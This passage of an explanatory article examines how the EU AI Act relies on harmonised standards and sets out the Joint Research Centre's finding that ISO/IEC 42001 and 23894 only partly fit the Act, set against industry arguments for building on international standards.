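# The Joint Research Centre's finding that ISO/IEC AI standards only partly meet the EU AI Act

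## How the AI Act relies on technical standards

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses, leaves most systems alone, and sets the most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applications or assesses who can get a loan. The Act describes these duties in broad terms. The details developers need to carry them out are left to technical standards, which are documents that set out methods agreed by committees of experts.

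While the EU was drafting the AI Act, a committee of the two world standards bodies, ISO and IEC, was already writing AI standards for use anywhere. This raised the question of whether Europe could use those standards for the Act or had to write its own. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, compared the international standards with the Act and found gaps, but parts of industry still wanted to build on them. The disagreement is partly about content and partly about law, because a standard acquires legal force in the EU only through a set procedure that most standards never go through.

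### What the Act leaves open

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The provider must have a quality management system, which means documented procedures for ensuring that its high-risk AI complies with the Act.

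These articles give few specifics. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. It does not specify which metric the maker of a CV-screening tool should use, what data they should test it on, or how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many. This is deliberate, as the European Commission describes the Act as setting result-oriented requirements and leaving the concrete technical solutions to standards and codes of practice.

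Since 1985, EU product law has left legislators to write the essential requirements and standards bodies to write the technical specifications for many products, including toys and machinery. Engineers can then update a specification without legislators having to amend the law. The AI Act extends this model somewhat because it also protects fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, which engineering committees have less experience specifying than physical properties such as the strength of a bolt.

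### From request to legal effect

The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested in support of an EU law. The Commission requested the AI standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European associations of national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21. The committee had participants from more than 20 countries, including companies of all sizes, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs, according to its secretariat's presentation *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025).

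A harmonised standard normally passes through these steps:

1. The Commission issues a standardisation request, which names the subjects and sets conditions. CEN and CENELEC may decline it. They accepted this one.
2. Working groups in JTC 21 draft the text by consensus.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry. Each national standards body invites comments in its own country and sends them on, and JTC 21 works through them.
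4. The national bodies hold a weighted vote on the final text. If it passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it as a European standard, with the prefix "EN".
5. The Commission assesses the published standard against the Act.
6. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

Only the last step creates the presumption of conformity. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to show that it does not comply. Because the presumption is limited to the requirements covered, every harmonised standard includes an annex, Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists what the standard leaves out.

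The basic rule in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* gives high-risk systems a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter (Articles 8 to 15). Article 17, which covers the quality management system, is in Section 3, so the rule, read literally, gives no presumption for it. Yet the Commission requested a harmonised standard on quality management and cited it first, in October 2026. A paragraph that legislators added to Article 40 in 2026 mentions a presumption for both sections, but as part of an order for further standards on products that fall under several laws at once. The Commission plainly treats quality management as part of the scheme, but the Act's wording supports this less clearly than one would expect.

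Several Commission officials hold the title of "European Counsellor" in JTC 21 and attend its plenary, working group and task group meetings during the drafting. The Commission says they observe and advise but do not draft. The committee's secretariat describes a larger role, in which the Commission's AI Office "participates actively" in the working groups and continuously assesses whether the drafts satisfy the request. The two accounts are compatible, since drafters have reason to listen to officials who will later help decide on citation, even if those officials write none of the text.

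### What "voluntary" means

Providers do not have to use harmonised standards, but those that don't must themselves show that they meet every requirement. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the technical documentation for a high-risk system must list the harmonised standards applied or, if none were applied, describe in detail the solutions adopted to meet the requirements and list any other standards used. A provider can therefore cite an ISO/IEC standard as evidence, but must still prove that its system complies. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 17*, the provider must also document in its quality management system how it will ensure compliance where it has not applied harmonised standards in full or where they do not cover all the requirements.

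For some providers, applying harmonised standards also affects who checks the system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* covers conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements before it goes on the market. A provider of biometric systems that has applied harmonised standards in full may assess itself or use a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. Otherwise it generally has to use a notified body. Most other uses on the Act's high-risk list allow self-assessment whether or not the provider has applied the standards. Some product laws also let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option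 only if it has also applied standards covering all the requirements in Section 2.

If harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission, under listed conditions, to write "common specifications" as a substitute. These also carry a presumption of conformity. Without either, a provider has to rely on its own reading of the law. The European Commission calls standards "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty".

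### The request and its ten areas

The Commission adopted its request for standards, Implementing Decision C(2023)3215, in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The request covers ten areas. The Commission had been in contact with the standards bodies since it proposed the law in April 2021, according to an October 2024 brief by the Joint Research Centre.

| Area | Article of the Act |
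| --- | --- |
| Risk management system | 9 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 |
| Record-keeping through logs | 12 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 |
| Human oversight | 14 |
| Accuracy | 15 |
| Robustness | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 |
| Quality management system for providers, including monitoring after sale | 17 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 |

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own. The standards bodies are to cover it in other standards, mainly the one on quality management.

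The first deadline for the standards was April 2025. By September 2024 CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays, and the request still reflected the draft law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) therefore repealed and replaced the old request. The new request covers the same ten areas, but its conditions follow the final text of the Act. The decision set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, about ten weeks later, which the committee also missed. The delay was one reason why the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The rules now apply from December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

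The request sets fairly demanding conditions that directly affect whether an existing standard could serve. Each harmonised standard must give specifications detailed enough to ensure compliance and, where applicable, objectively verifiable criteria and methods for testing against them. It must not contradict the Act's definitions. "Risk" must mean the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and risk management must continue throughout the life of the AI system. "Accuracy" must mean the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and statistical accuracy is only one possible measure of that ability.

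The standardisation request allows harmonised standards to be based wholly or partly on ISO or IEC standards, but only where the drafters can ensure compatibility with the "purpose and approach" of the Act, including its definitions, objectives and obligations.

### Three routes from ISO/IEC to Europe

The international texts come from ISO/IEC SC 42, a subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint technical committee for information technology. SC 42 began work in 2017, and its members are national standards bodies from around the world, including many from Europe. It answers to those members and has no mandate to implement EU law. The Vienna Agreement covers cooperation between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement covers cooperation between IEC and CENELEC. An SC 42 text can enter European use in three ways.

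To adopt an international standard unchanged, CEN and CENELEC submit the finished text to their members for approval and publish it under the prefix "EN ISO/IEC". National bodies must then adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

In parallel development, the international and European committees work on a single draft, with enquiries and votes at both levels, so that it becomes an international and a European standard at the same time. European drafters can push for changes while the text is still open, but they cannot impose them because countries outside Europe also vote on it.

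JTC 21 can write its own standard and refer to an international one for a particular method or term. The Commission's standardisation request restricts such references. JTC 21 cannot claim that a clause covers a legal requirement if the clause only refers to another standard that deals with it. If a harmonised standard depends on another with a different focus or objectives, its foreword and Annex Z must state the differences. The drafters are also to avoid chains in which one standard refers to a second, which refers to a third.

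The prefix "EN" means that the European bodies adopted the text, which is step four of the procedure above. It does not by itself give a presumption of conformity. For that, the standard must also fulfil a Commission request, show in an Annex Z which requirements it covers, pass the Commission's assessment and be cited in the Official Journal. EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024, for example, is a European standard on AI risk management, the first of the ten areas, and JTC 21 is responsible for it. Yet a provider that follows it fully gains no presumption that it has met Article 9, because the text is the international guidance of 2023 under a European number and the Commission has not cited it.

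### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is one of two international standards that come up repeatedly in the dispute. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes through which an organisation governs its AI. It applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, whatever its size or sector. It shares its basic structure with ISO's standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), so a company that already uses either one can add AI to a structure its staff know.

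The organisation first decides what the management system will cover. Its leadership adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Staff then assess the risks, choose how to treat them, and separately assess how the AI systems could affect individuals and society. Internal audits and management reviews follow, and the organisation has to correct any problems they reveal. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality, the AI life cycle and relations with suppliers. The organisation does not have to apply them all, but it must justify in writing each one it includes or leaves out.

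ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements, so an outside body can audit an organisation against it and issue a certificate. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic are among the companies that hold one, and business customers increasingly ask suppliers for it. The certificate attests that the organisation's management system, within a stated scope, met the standard at the time of the audit, but not that any particular AI product is accurate, safe or compliant with the AI Act. The European Commission gives ISO/IEC 42001 as its example of a standard whose goals and definitions do not match the Act, and says it requested a separate quality management standard for that reason.

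ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, provides guidance on managing AI risk. It adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard that many large organisations already follow. It follows the ISO 31000 process (establish the context, then identify, analyse, evaluate and treat the risks, and keep monitoring them) and adds what is particular to AI at each stage. Its annexes list objectives an organisation might want to protect, such as fairness or security, and common sources of AI risk, such as poor training data or a high degree of automation. They also match risk management tasks to the stages of a system's life.

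Risk managers use ISO/IEC 23894 as a handbook, often alongside ISO/IEC 42001, which requires a risk assessment but gives less guidance on how to carry one out. All of the advice in ISO/IEC 23894 is phrased as "should", so it contains no requirements that an auditor could use to pass or fail an organisation. For this reason, there is no certification to ISO/IEC 23894 comparable to that for ISO/IEC 42001.

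## The JRC's case that the international standards fall short

The JRC's first assessment of ISO/IEC 42001 was favourable. In *AI Standardisation Landscape*, Nativi and De Nigris (2021) scored 22 technical documents for the JRC against the draft AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42001, then also a draft, ranked first. In October 2024, the JRC's brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* described the same standard as "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act. Both the Act and the standard had changed by then, but the JRC had also changed how it assessed standards, which probably explains more of the difference.

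### How the JRC's assessment changed

Nativi and De Nigris started with about 140 AI-related specifications from ISO and IEC, the engineers' association IEEE, the European telecoms body ETSI and the International Telecommunication Union. They narrowed these to about 90 that dealt with AI risks, then analysed the full text of 22 from ISO/IEC and ETSI.

To assess those 22 standards, the JRC split the draft Act's eight requirements into 24 sub-requirements and drew up keywords for each requirement. A program searched the standards for the keywords, and experts judged whether the matching passages were relevant. A standard scored 1 on a sub-requirement if it had any relevant passage and 0 otherwise. Its score for each requirement was the average of its sub-requirement scores, and its total was the average of its nonzero requirement scores.

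ISO/IEC 42001 got 0.79, with full marks for human oversight, for quality management and for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It had nothing on record-keeping, but the method left zeros out of the average. (Counting that zero would lower the total to 0.70, still the highest.) ISO/IEC 23894 came third with 0.66 and had something relevant to all eight requirements. Only three sub-requirements had no match in any of the standards:

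- data practices for AI that does not learn from training data
- the rule that a system must have a single technical documentation file
- the duty to consider whether children will have access to the system

Nativi and De Nigris concluded that work on the Act's requirements could build on existing standards.

This method shows whether a standard covers a topic, but not whether it covers it adequately. One vague recommendation scored the same as a detailed requirement. The keyword "risk" also matches both a risk to a company's profits and a risk to a job applicant. The experts could have separated the two when they read the passages, but they had no legal definition to apply. Legislators added the Act's definition of risk during the later negotiations, according to *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, a 2024 presentation by André, a Commission official.

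In January 2023 the JRC replaced the scoring method with expert review. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update*, had two experts assess each document separately with a common questionnaire and then agree on a score for both breadth and depth of coverage. They also followed stricter criteria from discussions in JTC 21's own advisory group, and so disregarded documents without binding requirements and drafts that might not be ready in time. The review found more gaps than the 2021 study, partly because of these criteria.

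The study looked at eight IEEE documents that might fill gaps in the ISO/IEC standards. A draft on algorithmic bias was well ahead of the comparable ISO/IEC work. A draft on transparency had useful material on human oversight and on logging an AI system's decisions, although its highest levels called for explanations that current methods might not be able to give.

Soler Garrido and colleagues also considered IEEE 7000, which describes how to turn ethical values such as fairness into product requirements that a reviewer can trace. They praised it for being prescriptive and focused on products, unlike the ISO/IEC standards they had reviewed, but did not think it was sufficient either. It mainly covers the early stages of design, and because companies choose the values themselves, they could follow the standard and still miss the risks that the Act addresses. Soler Garrido and colleagues recommended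 that European standards combine material from IEEE and ISO/IEC, and expected most of the international material to come from ISO/IEC.

On 17 May 2023, days before the Commission issued its request, the JRC published *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al., 2023). The report assessed the standards that JTC 21 was considering for the Act. It found that the international standards among them "partially cover" the requirements, which is much milder than rejecting them, and that JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps. It also suggested additions to the scope of future European standards and pointed to other existing standards that could help.

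Two later publications relate what the May 2023 report found on the individual standards. Cecilia Panigutti, one of its co-authors, also contributed to a paper on documenting AI systems by Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024), in *AI Cards*. According to that paper, the JRC found both ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 insufficient for the Act's risk management requirements, partly because they define risk without relating it to harm to individuals. (The paper still used both standards to work out what a provider should document until harmonised standards arrive.)

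The other account is *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Werry, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden. They report that the JRC found limited coverage of logging and record-keeping in ISO/IEC 42001. They say the standard treats both as optional controls, whereas Article 12 of the Act makes logging mandatory. The JRC assessed a draft of the standard.

### The four objections

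The JRC's full set of objections appeared in an AI Office webinar on 30 May 2024, after ISO/IEC 42001 had been published and the text of the Act was settled. Evas (2024), in *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*, explained the legal requirements for the Commission. Josep Soler Garrido of the JRC, lead author of both 2023 studies, then listed four ways in which ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 did not match those requirements. The October brief made the same objections to international AI standards in general.

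The most important objection concerns the meaning of risk. ISO generally defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives. The effect can be good or bad, so an unexpectedly successful product also counts as a risk. The Act's definition covers only harm, and Article 9 concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Evas pointed out that the Act's definition of risk matches those in other EU product law and in ISO's own safety guide, ISO/IEC Guide 51. ISO therefore has two concepts of risk, one from product safety and one from corporate management, and the two AI standards use the second. The dispute therefore looks less like one between Europe and the rest of the world.

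*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that the gap is conceptual and so could not be closed by adding an annex to the international standard. This seems too strong. An organisation can make the safety of other people one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 23894 lists fairness as a possible objective. The weakness is that the organisation is free to leave such objectives out.

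The second objection is that the international standards focus on organisations, while the Act regulates products, so a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can still sell an AI system that makes bad decisions. The Joint Research Centre wants standards that cover the system itself, from the first idea through development to monitoring and updates after sale.

Third, the JRC objects that the standards offer guidance where the Act needs requirements. ISO/IEC 23894 only gives guidance, so it cannot create a presumption of conformity. The objection applies less to ISO/IEC 42001, which does set requirements, though mostly for the company's procedures. The JRC wants clear criteria that providers can apply and assessors can verify, and it warned that a long list of abstract requirements would be "highly counterproductive".

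The JRC's last objection is that existing international standards have gaps in technical coverage and do not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. The standards request does not cover the Act's separate duties for general-purpose AI models, but a high-risk system can contain such a model, as when a recruitment tool uses a large language model to summarise CVs. These gaps are a good reason to update the international standards, but a weaker reason to replace them with European standards, which will also become outdated.

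### A CV-screening tool under both approaches

Suppose a vendor sells software that screens CVs. Each year the software screens 50,000 qualified applicants, 10,000 of whom have taken a career break to look after children. It wrongly rejects 15% of this group but only 5% of the others. If it rejected both groups at the lower rate, 1,000 more qualified parents would get through each year. Retraining the software on better data would close the gap and cost €400,000. The vendor expects the gap to cost it €150,000 in complaints and lost contracts over the product's lifetime.

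Suppose the vendor assesses risks only to its own objectives, which are profit and a good reputation. The expected loss is well below the cost of the fix, so the risk manager accepts the risk, records the reasons and schedules a review for next year. This is competent risk management by the standard of those objectives, but it takes the rejected applicants into account only to the extent that they cost the vendor money.

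Under Article 9, the vendor first has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights. Discrimination is one of these risks here, because most people who take such breaks are women. The vendor then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, in this case a 15% chance of losing a job opportunity.

Next, the vendor has to choose measures in the order set by Article 9. It must first eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. If a risk remains, it must add suitable controls, such as having a recruiter check rejected applications from people with career breaks. It also has to inform the employers who use the software and, where appropriate, train them. Retraining the software is technically feasible, so the vendor can't just put a warning in the manual instead. Article 9 also doesn't allow it to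 do nothing in order to save €250,000.

The vendor must also test the software before selling it, using metrics and thresholds set in advance. For example, it might require that the two groups' error rates differ by no more than two percentage points. Once employers use the software, monitoring data feed back into the assessment. If some employers use it to select apprentices, the vendor must also consider the effects on applicants under 18.

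Article 9 does not specify whether two percentage points is the right threshold, and it does not require software that never rejects a good candidate. A harmonised standard is supposed to help vendors make such choices. A conscientious vendor could also reach the same result with the international standards by adopting fair treatment of applicants as an objective under ISO/IEC 23894. ISO/IEC 42001 would require it to assess the effects on individuals in any case. The JRC is concerned about vendors that do not make fairness an objective.

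### Where the JRC would reuse international work

The October 2024 brief comments on what the standards should contain in each of the ten areas of the Commission's request. The JRC's view of existing work varies a good deal between areas.

| Area | Existing work the JRC mentions | What the new standard should add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | ISO/IEC takes a "very different approach"; EU product safety standards are a better reference | Risks to people, including their fundamental rights; tests showing that the measures work |
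| Data | ISO/IEC work leaves out several aspects | Data measures tied to the identified risks; methods for bias and representativeness |
| Record-keeping | None | A logging plan and a minimum set of information to record |
| Transparency | A forthcoming ISO/IEC taxonomy could be a "solid foundation" | Requirements for the information that providers give to users |
| Human oversight | None | Rules for choosing oversight measures and testing whether they work |
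| Accuracy | Standards in development for some types of system, such as computer vision | General rules for justifying metrics and thresholds |
| Robustness | ISO/IEC techniques for some types of system | Criteria for choosing measures and test conditions |
| Cybersecurity | The ISO/IEC 27000 family, for the underlying IT | Protection against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data |
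| Quality management | EU product safety standards; some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 | Everything in Article 17, over the product's whole life |
| Conformity assessment | ISO's general standards on the subject | Procedures for AI and criteria for assessors' competence |

Much of the international work that the JRC would reuse is not about AI. The ISO/IEC 27000 family deals with information security in general, and ISO's conformity assessment standards apply to all kinds of products. The clearest exception is the transparency taxonomy, a structured list of the information people may need about an AI system, but the JRC set the condition that the published version sufficiently cover the risks to individuals and society.

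The Joint Research Centre found no existing text adequate for risk management. It recommended EU product safety standards as a reference, but drafters would have to add the software life cycle and the protection of fundamental rights. It also expected providers to justify their data choices with evidence. The CV vendor, for instance, would have to show that its training data adequately represent applicants with career breaks.

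In 2021, ISO/IEC 42001 scored full marks for both human oversight and quality management. In 2024, however, the JRC mentioned no ISO/IEC text for human oversight. For quality management, it thought a new standard could refer to some technical and organisational clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, provided the focus remained on the risks the Act addresses.

In the brief, the JRC accepted that a general standard may not be able to set accuracy thresholds for every system or list every useful oversight measure, so it asked for requirements on how providers choose and test their measures. The CV vendor would still pick its own threshold, but would have to justify it. This somewhat narrows the contrast with the international standards, because a European standard would also largely regulate process. Unlike under the international standards, however, that process would have to aim at protecting the applicants.

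### Who stands behind the findings

The October 2024 brief carries a disclaimer that it gives its authors' views and not necessarily the Commission's official position, so the Commission had not formally adopted its findings. But three of its seven authors, Tatjana Evas, Antoine-Alexandre André and Thierry Boulangé, came from DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. Evas and André had also co-written the May 2023 report. With policy officials among its authors, that report was hardly independent of the Commission, although Soler Garrido and colleagues described it as independent. The Commission's later statements therefore establish its official position but are weak as a second opinion on the JRC's analysis.

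That position became public with the webinar of May 2024. Adam Leon Smith's post on the draft European quality management standard, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the AI Office indicated then that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the final Act. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked whether JTC 21 relied too much on ISO standards, and referred to the JRC's reports. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) answered that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not align with the AI Act", for instance because ISO understands risk as organisational risk.

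In the same reply, the European Commission wrote that some international standards might still suit the Act, partly because many European experts had helped to write them with EU law in mind.

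## The case for building on the international standards

Several industry associations want Europe to use the international standards far more widely than the Commission will accept. They published their main papers between May and July 2025, after the JRC's October 2024 brief, but hardly address its objections. Their arguments are mostly about cost, trade and compatibility.

### What industry asked for

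The most specific proposals come from Bitkom's *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* ("Creating competitive AI Act standards"), a paper of May 2025. Bitkom is a German digital industry association with more than 2,200 member companies. It complained that JTC 21 was working too slowly and that many of its projects were too detailed. It also objected to "homegrown European standards", which it said made the results less compatible with international practice and less usable across industries. Bitkom asked the Commission for four things:

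- Move the deadlines for high-risk AI by at least 24 months. (Legislators later granted 16 months for the uses listed in the Act and 12 for AI in regulated products.)
- Build on established practice wherever possible. For quality management this means ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001, for risk management ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894, and for products such as medical devices the standards of that sector.
- Base the conformity assessment standard entirely on the documents of CASCO, ISO's committee on the subject.
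- Cut the number of projects and cover only what the Act strictly requires.

Bitkom's second demand is that JTC 21 write technical requirements that companies can carry out within their existing management systems, instead of defining separate quality or risk management for AI. This is more moderate than it looks, because Bitkom does not claim that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should prove compliance with the Act. A European standard could still require the CV vendor to test for unequal error rates, and the vendor would run the test under its ISO 9001 procedures. One could accept most of the gaps the JRC found and still agree with Bitkom that the requirements to fill them belong in existing management systems. Bitkom and the JRC already hold similar positions on conformity assessment, since the JRC also pointed to ISO's general standards.

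DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association that says it represents over 45,000 businesses, goes further in *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), published the same month. It claims that existing international standards, including those from IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union as well as ISO and IEC, can meet "most regulatory needs", even in AI, and should be "fully adopted". This claim carries less weight than the JRC's reviews because DIGITALEUROPE, unlike the JRC, does not compare any of the standards with the articles of the Act.

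The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which speaks for companies worldwide, argues in *AI governance and standards* (July 2025) that regional standards should be fully compatible with international ones and "wherever possible identical" to them. The ICC treats ISO/IEC 42001 as the cornerstone and wants laws to refer to it, along with ISO/IEC 23894 and the newer guidance on impact assessment, ISO/IEC 42005. It accepts that standards often grow out of the needs of technology developers and users rather than those of regulators. It also accepts that standards bodies define AI risk differently, but considers it unclear whether those differences will matter much in practice.

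Neither Bitkom nor the ICC mentions the JRC. DIGITALEUROPE mentions it once, to suggest that it could do more to define criteria for harmonised standards. The JRC had by then done much of that work, and its conclusions did not favour DIGITALEUROPE's position. All three are therefore responding to the European-only approach in general, and none rebuts the finding that the international standards define risk in the wrong way for the Act.

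In 2026 the emphasis shifted to timing. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (February 2026) argues that companies usually need at least 12 months after the Commission cites a standard to build it into their products and procedures. Smaller firms had raised similar concerns a year earlier. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, with particular attention to start-ups and small firms. According to *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI site about the study, the timelines were unrealistic for most organisations, especially smaller ones. This is a good argument for later deadlines, but it supports building on the international standards only if they would have been ready sooner.

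### One system for all markets

A company that sells the same recruitment software in Germany, Canada and Japan would prefer one set of definitions and procedures, and ideally one audit. The ICC argues that separate regional requirements raise compliance costs for businesses of all sizes and slow the adoption of AI. DIGITALEUROPE adds that companies find it harder to fit into global supply chains when European standards depart from international ones.

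*Alignment between European and International standards* (2025), by Workstream 4 of the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, provides some evidence that this concern extends beyond large technology firms. Orgalim, an industry body, led the workstream, and small-business, consumer, environmental and trade union organisations also took part. Together they rated the arguments for international and homegrown standards as having low, medium or high importance.

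| | Arguments rated "high" | Risks rated "high" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International standards | One standard worldwide, with economies of scale; a larger pool of knowledge; fewer trade barriers | Less reflection of European values, because international bodies include stakeholders differently |
| Homegrown standards | More European influence; closer focus on EU policy; better support for societal groups | Higher costs if other regions do not adopt them; fewer experts in niche sectors |

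These ratings are opinions about standards in general. The workstream used machinery as its case study, left AI to another group, and did not measure the cost of divergence.

The argument is weaker where the Act imposes requirements that other markets don't, because a provider has to meet them in the EU whichever standard it uses. A shared standard saves money only on the requirements that markets have in common. International bodies could also achieve compatibility by adopting European standards. HLF Workstream 4 thought this possible but gave it only medium importance.

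### Certificates and procedures already in place

Bitkom points out that about 1.25 million sites worldwide hold ISO 9001 certificates, according to ISO's survey for 2023. Companies have paid for the procedures, training and audits behind those certificates and do not want to build a second quality management system.

The figure shows how widespread ISO 9001 is, but it is of little use for estimating the cost of the AI Act because it covers organisations of every kind, most of which presumably do not sell high-risk AI. The relevant cost is that of what a certified provider would have to add, and JTC 21's text appears to keep this fairly low. The October 2025 draft of its quality management standard, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), does not require a separate system and describes building the requirements into existing processes as desirable. Separate annexes match the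 draft's clauses to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company can see which procedures it may be able to reuse.

This comes close to what Bitkom wanted, although the document is still a quality management standard written specifically for AI. Certified companies will have extra work, such as reporting serious incidents and monitoring systems after sale, but an international standard would not have spared them this work because the Act itself requires it.

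Industry's argument about time is stronger. The Joint Research Centre acknowledged in October 2024 that writing a standard from scratch can take significant time, and that Europe could use ISO and IEC work. But some of the international standards were also unfinished. In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE cited a committee estimate that supporting international standards would arrive between April and September of that year. ISO/IEC 42001 had been available since December 2023, but it covers only part of what the Commission requested.

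### Trade rules

The code of practice in the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade says standards bodies should use relevant international standards as a basis for their own. This gives industry a legal argument as well as a commercial one. European practice follows the same preference. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's came from IEC, according to figures quoted in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, says European work relies "preferably on international standards" where they align with the Act.

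The rules favouring international standards have exceptions. The WTO code lets a standards body depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate, for instance because it gives too little protection. The agreements linking the European bodies to ISO and IEC give priority to international work only if it meets European legislative and market requirements. If the JRC's findings are correct, they are the kind of evidence that would justify an exception.

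But the WTO code also applies to the relevant parts of a standard. Even if the definition of risk in ISO/IEC 42001 were unsuitable, JTC 21 would still have to consider its clauses on, say, staff competence or document control. Trade rules therefore favour reusing the parts that fit, as the JRC also recommended, and give little support to adopting the whole text unchanged.

### Adding the missing requirements to ISO/IEC 42001

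Europe could also have kept ISO/IEC 42001 and added whatever the Act requires. HLF Workstream 4 explains that European bodies can adopt an international standard with "common modifications", which change the text for the European market. This would fit the standard's scope, which already includes helping organisations meet the requirements that apply to them. For a provider in the EU, those include the AI Act.

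In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission called the differences between ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 "foundational" because they concern the concept of risk and the overall purpose of the management system. Redefining risk is harder than adding a missing clause on incident reports, because a new definition changes the meaning of every clause that uses the word.

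Building on ISO's framework is possible despite the difficulty, and JTC 21's draft shows how much of it can be kept. The draft takes its definitions of competence, conformity and effectiveness from ISO's common text for management systems. One clause covers risks to the functioning of the management system, and another, in the part on developing the product, covers risks from the AI. According to the draft's introduction, the requirements address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

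A modified ISO/IEC 42001 could probably have done the same, but companies would have gained little. An existing certificate would cover only the international text, so a certified provider would still have to meet the European additions and show that it had. Revising ISO/IEC 42001 itself to include the European requirements worldwide would bring a larger benefit, but standards bodies outside Europe would have to agree to requirements written for a law that does not bind their countries.

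### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires on harm to people

The JRC's most important objection was that the international standards concern risks to the organisation. Industry can partly answer this with the text of ISO/IEC 42001, which the associations could have used more than they did.

India has adopted the standard word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty". Unlike ISO's general definition, it does not mention the organisation's objectives, though the scope describes the standard as helping an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives". The definition still covers good effects as well as bad.

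ISO/IEC 42001 includes a separate duty to assess effects on individuals and society in its main clauses on planning (6.1.4) and operation (8.4), so this duty is not among the controls that an organisation can leave out with a written justification. A company that looked only at its own profits would not conform. The ICC also mentions controls on the design and development of individual systems and the data they use. It is therefore unfair to describe the standard as concerned only with the company.

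An impact assessment does not by itself reduce harm. According to *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, published by the British technology association techUK, impact assessments identify foreseeable effects, whereas risk assessments set strategies for mitigation. ISO/IEC 42001 gives organisations considerable freedom in choosing those strategies, since it avoids specific guidance on how to manage risk and lets them combine other frameworks with their own experience.

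The impact assessment would require the CV vendor from the earlier example to find and record that its software wrongly rejects qualified parents more often than other applicants. The vendor could then retrain the software, or it could weigh the impact against the €400,000 cost of retraining and leave the software unchanged. Article 9 rules out the second option but ISO/IEC 42001 does not, so the impact assessment only partly answers the JRC's objection about risk.

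ISO/IEC 42005 provides some of the method. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) describes it as guidance for identifying, evaluating and documenting how AI systems may affect individuals, groups and society. The ICC says it covers benefits as well as harms. The standard could help a provider prepare evidence for Article 9, but because it is guidance, it has the same limitation as ISO/IEC 23894.

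### Who would benefit

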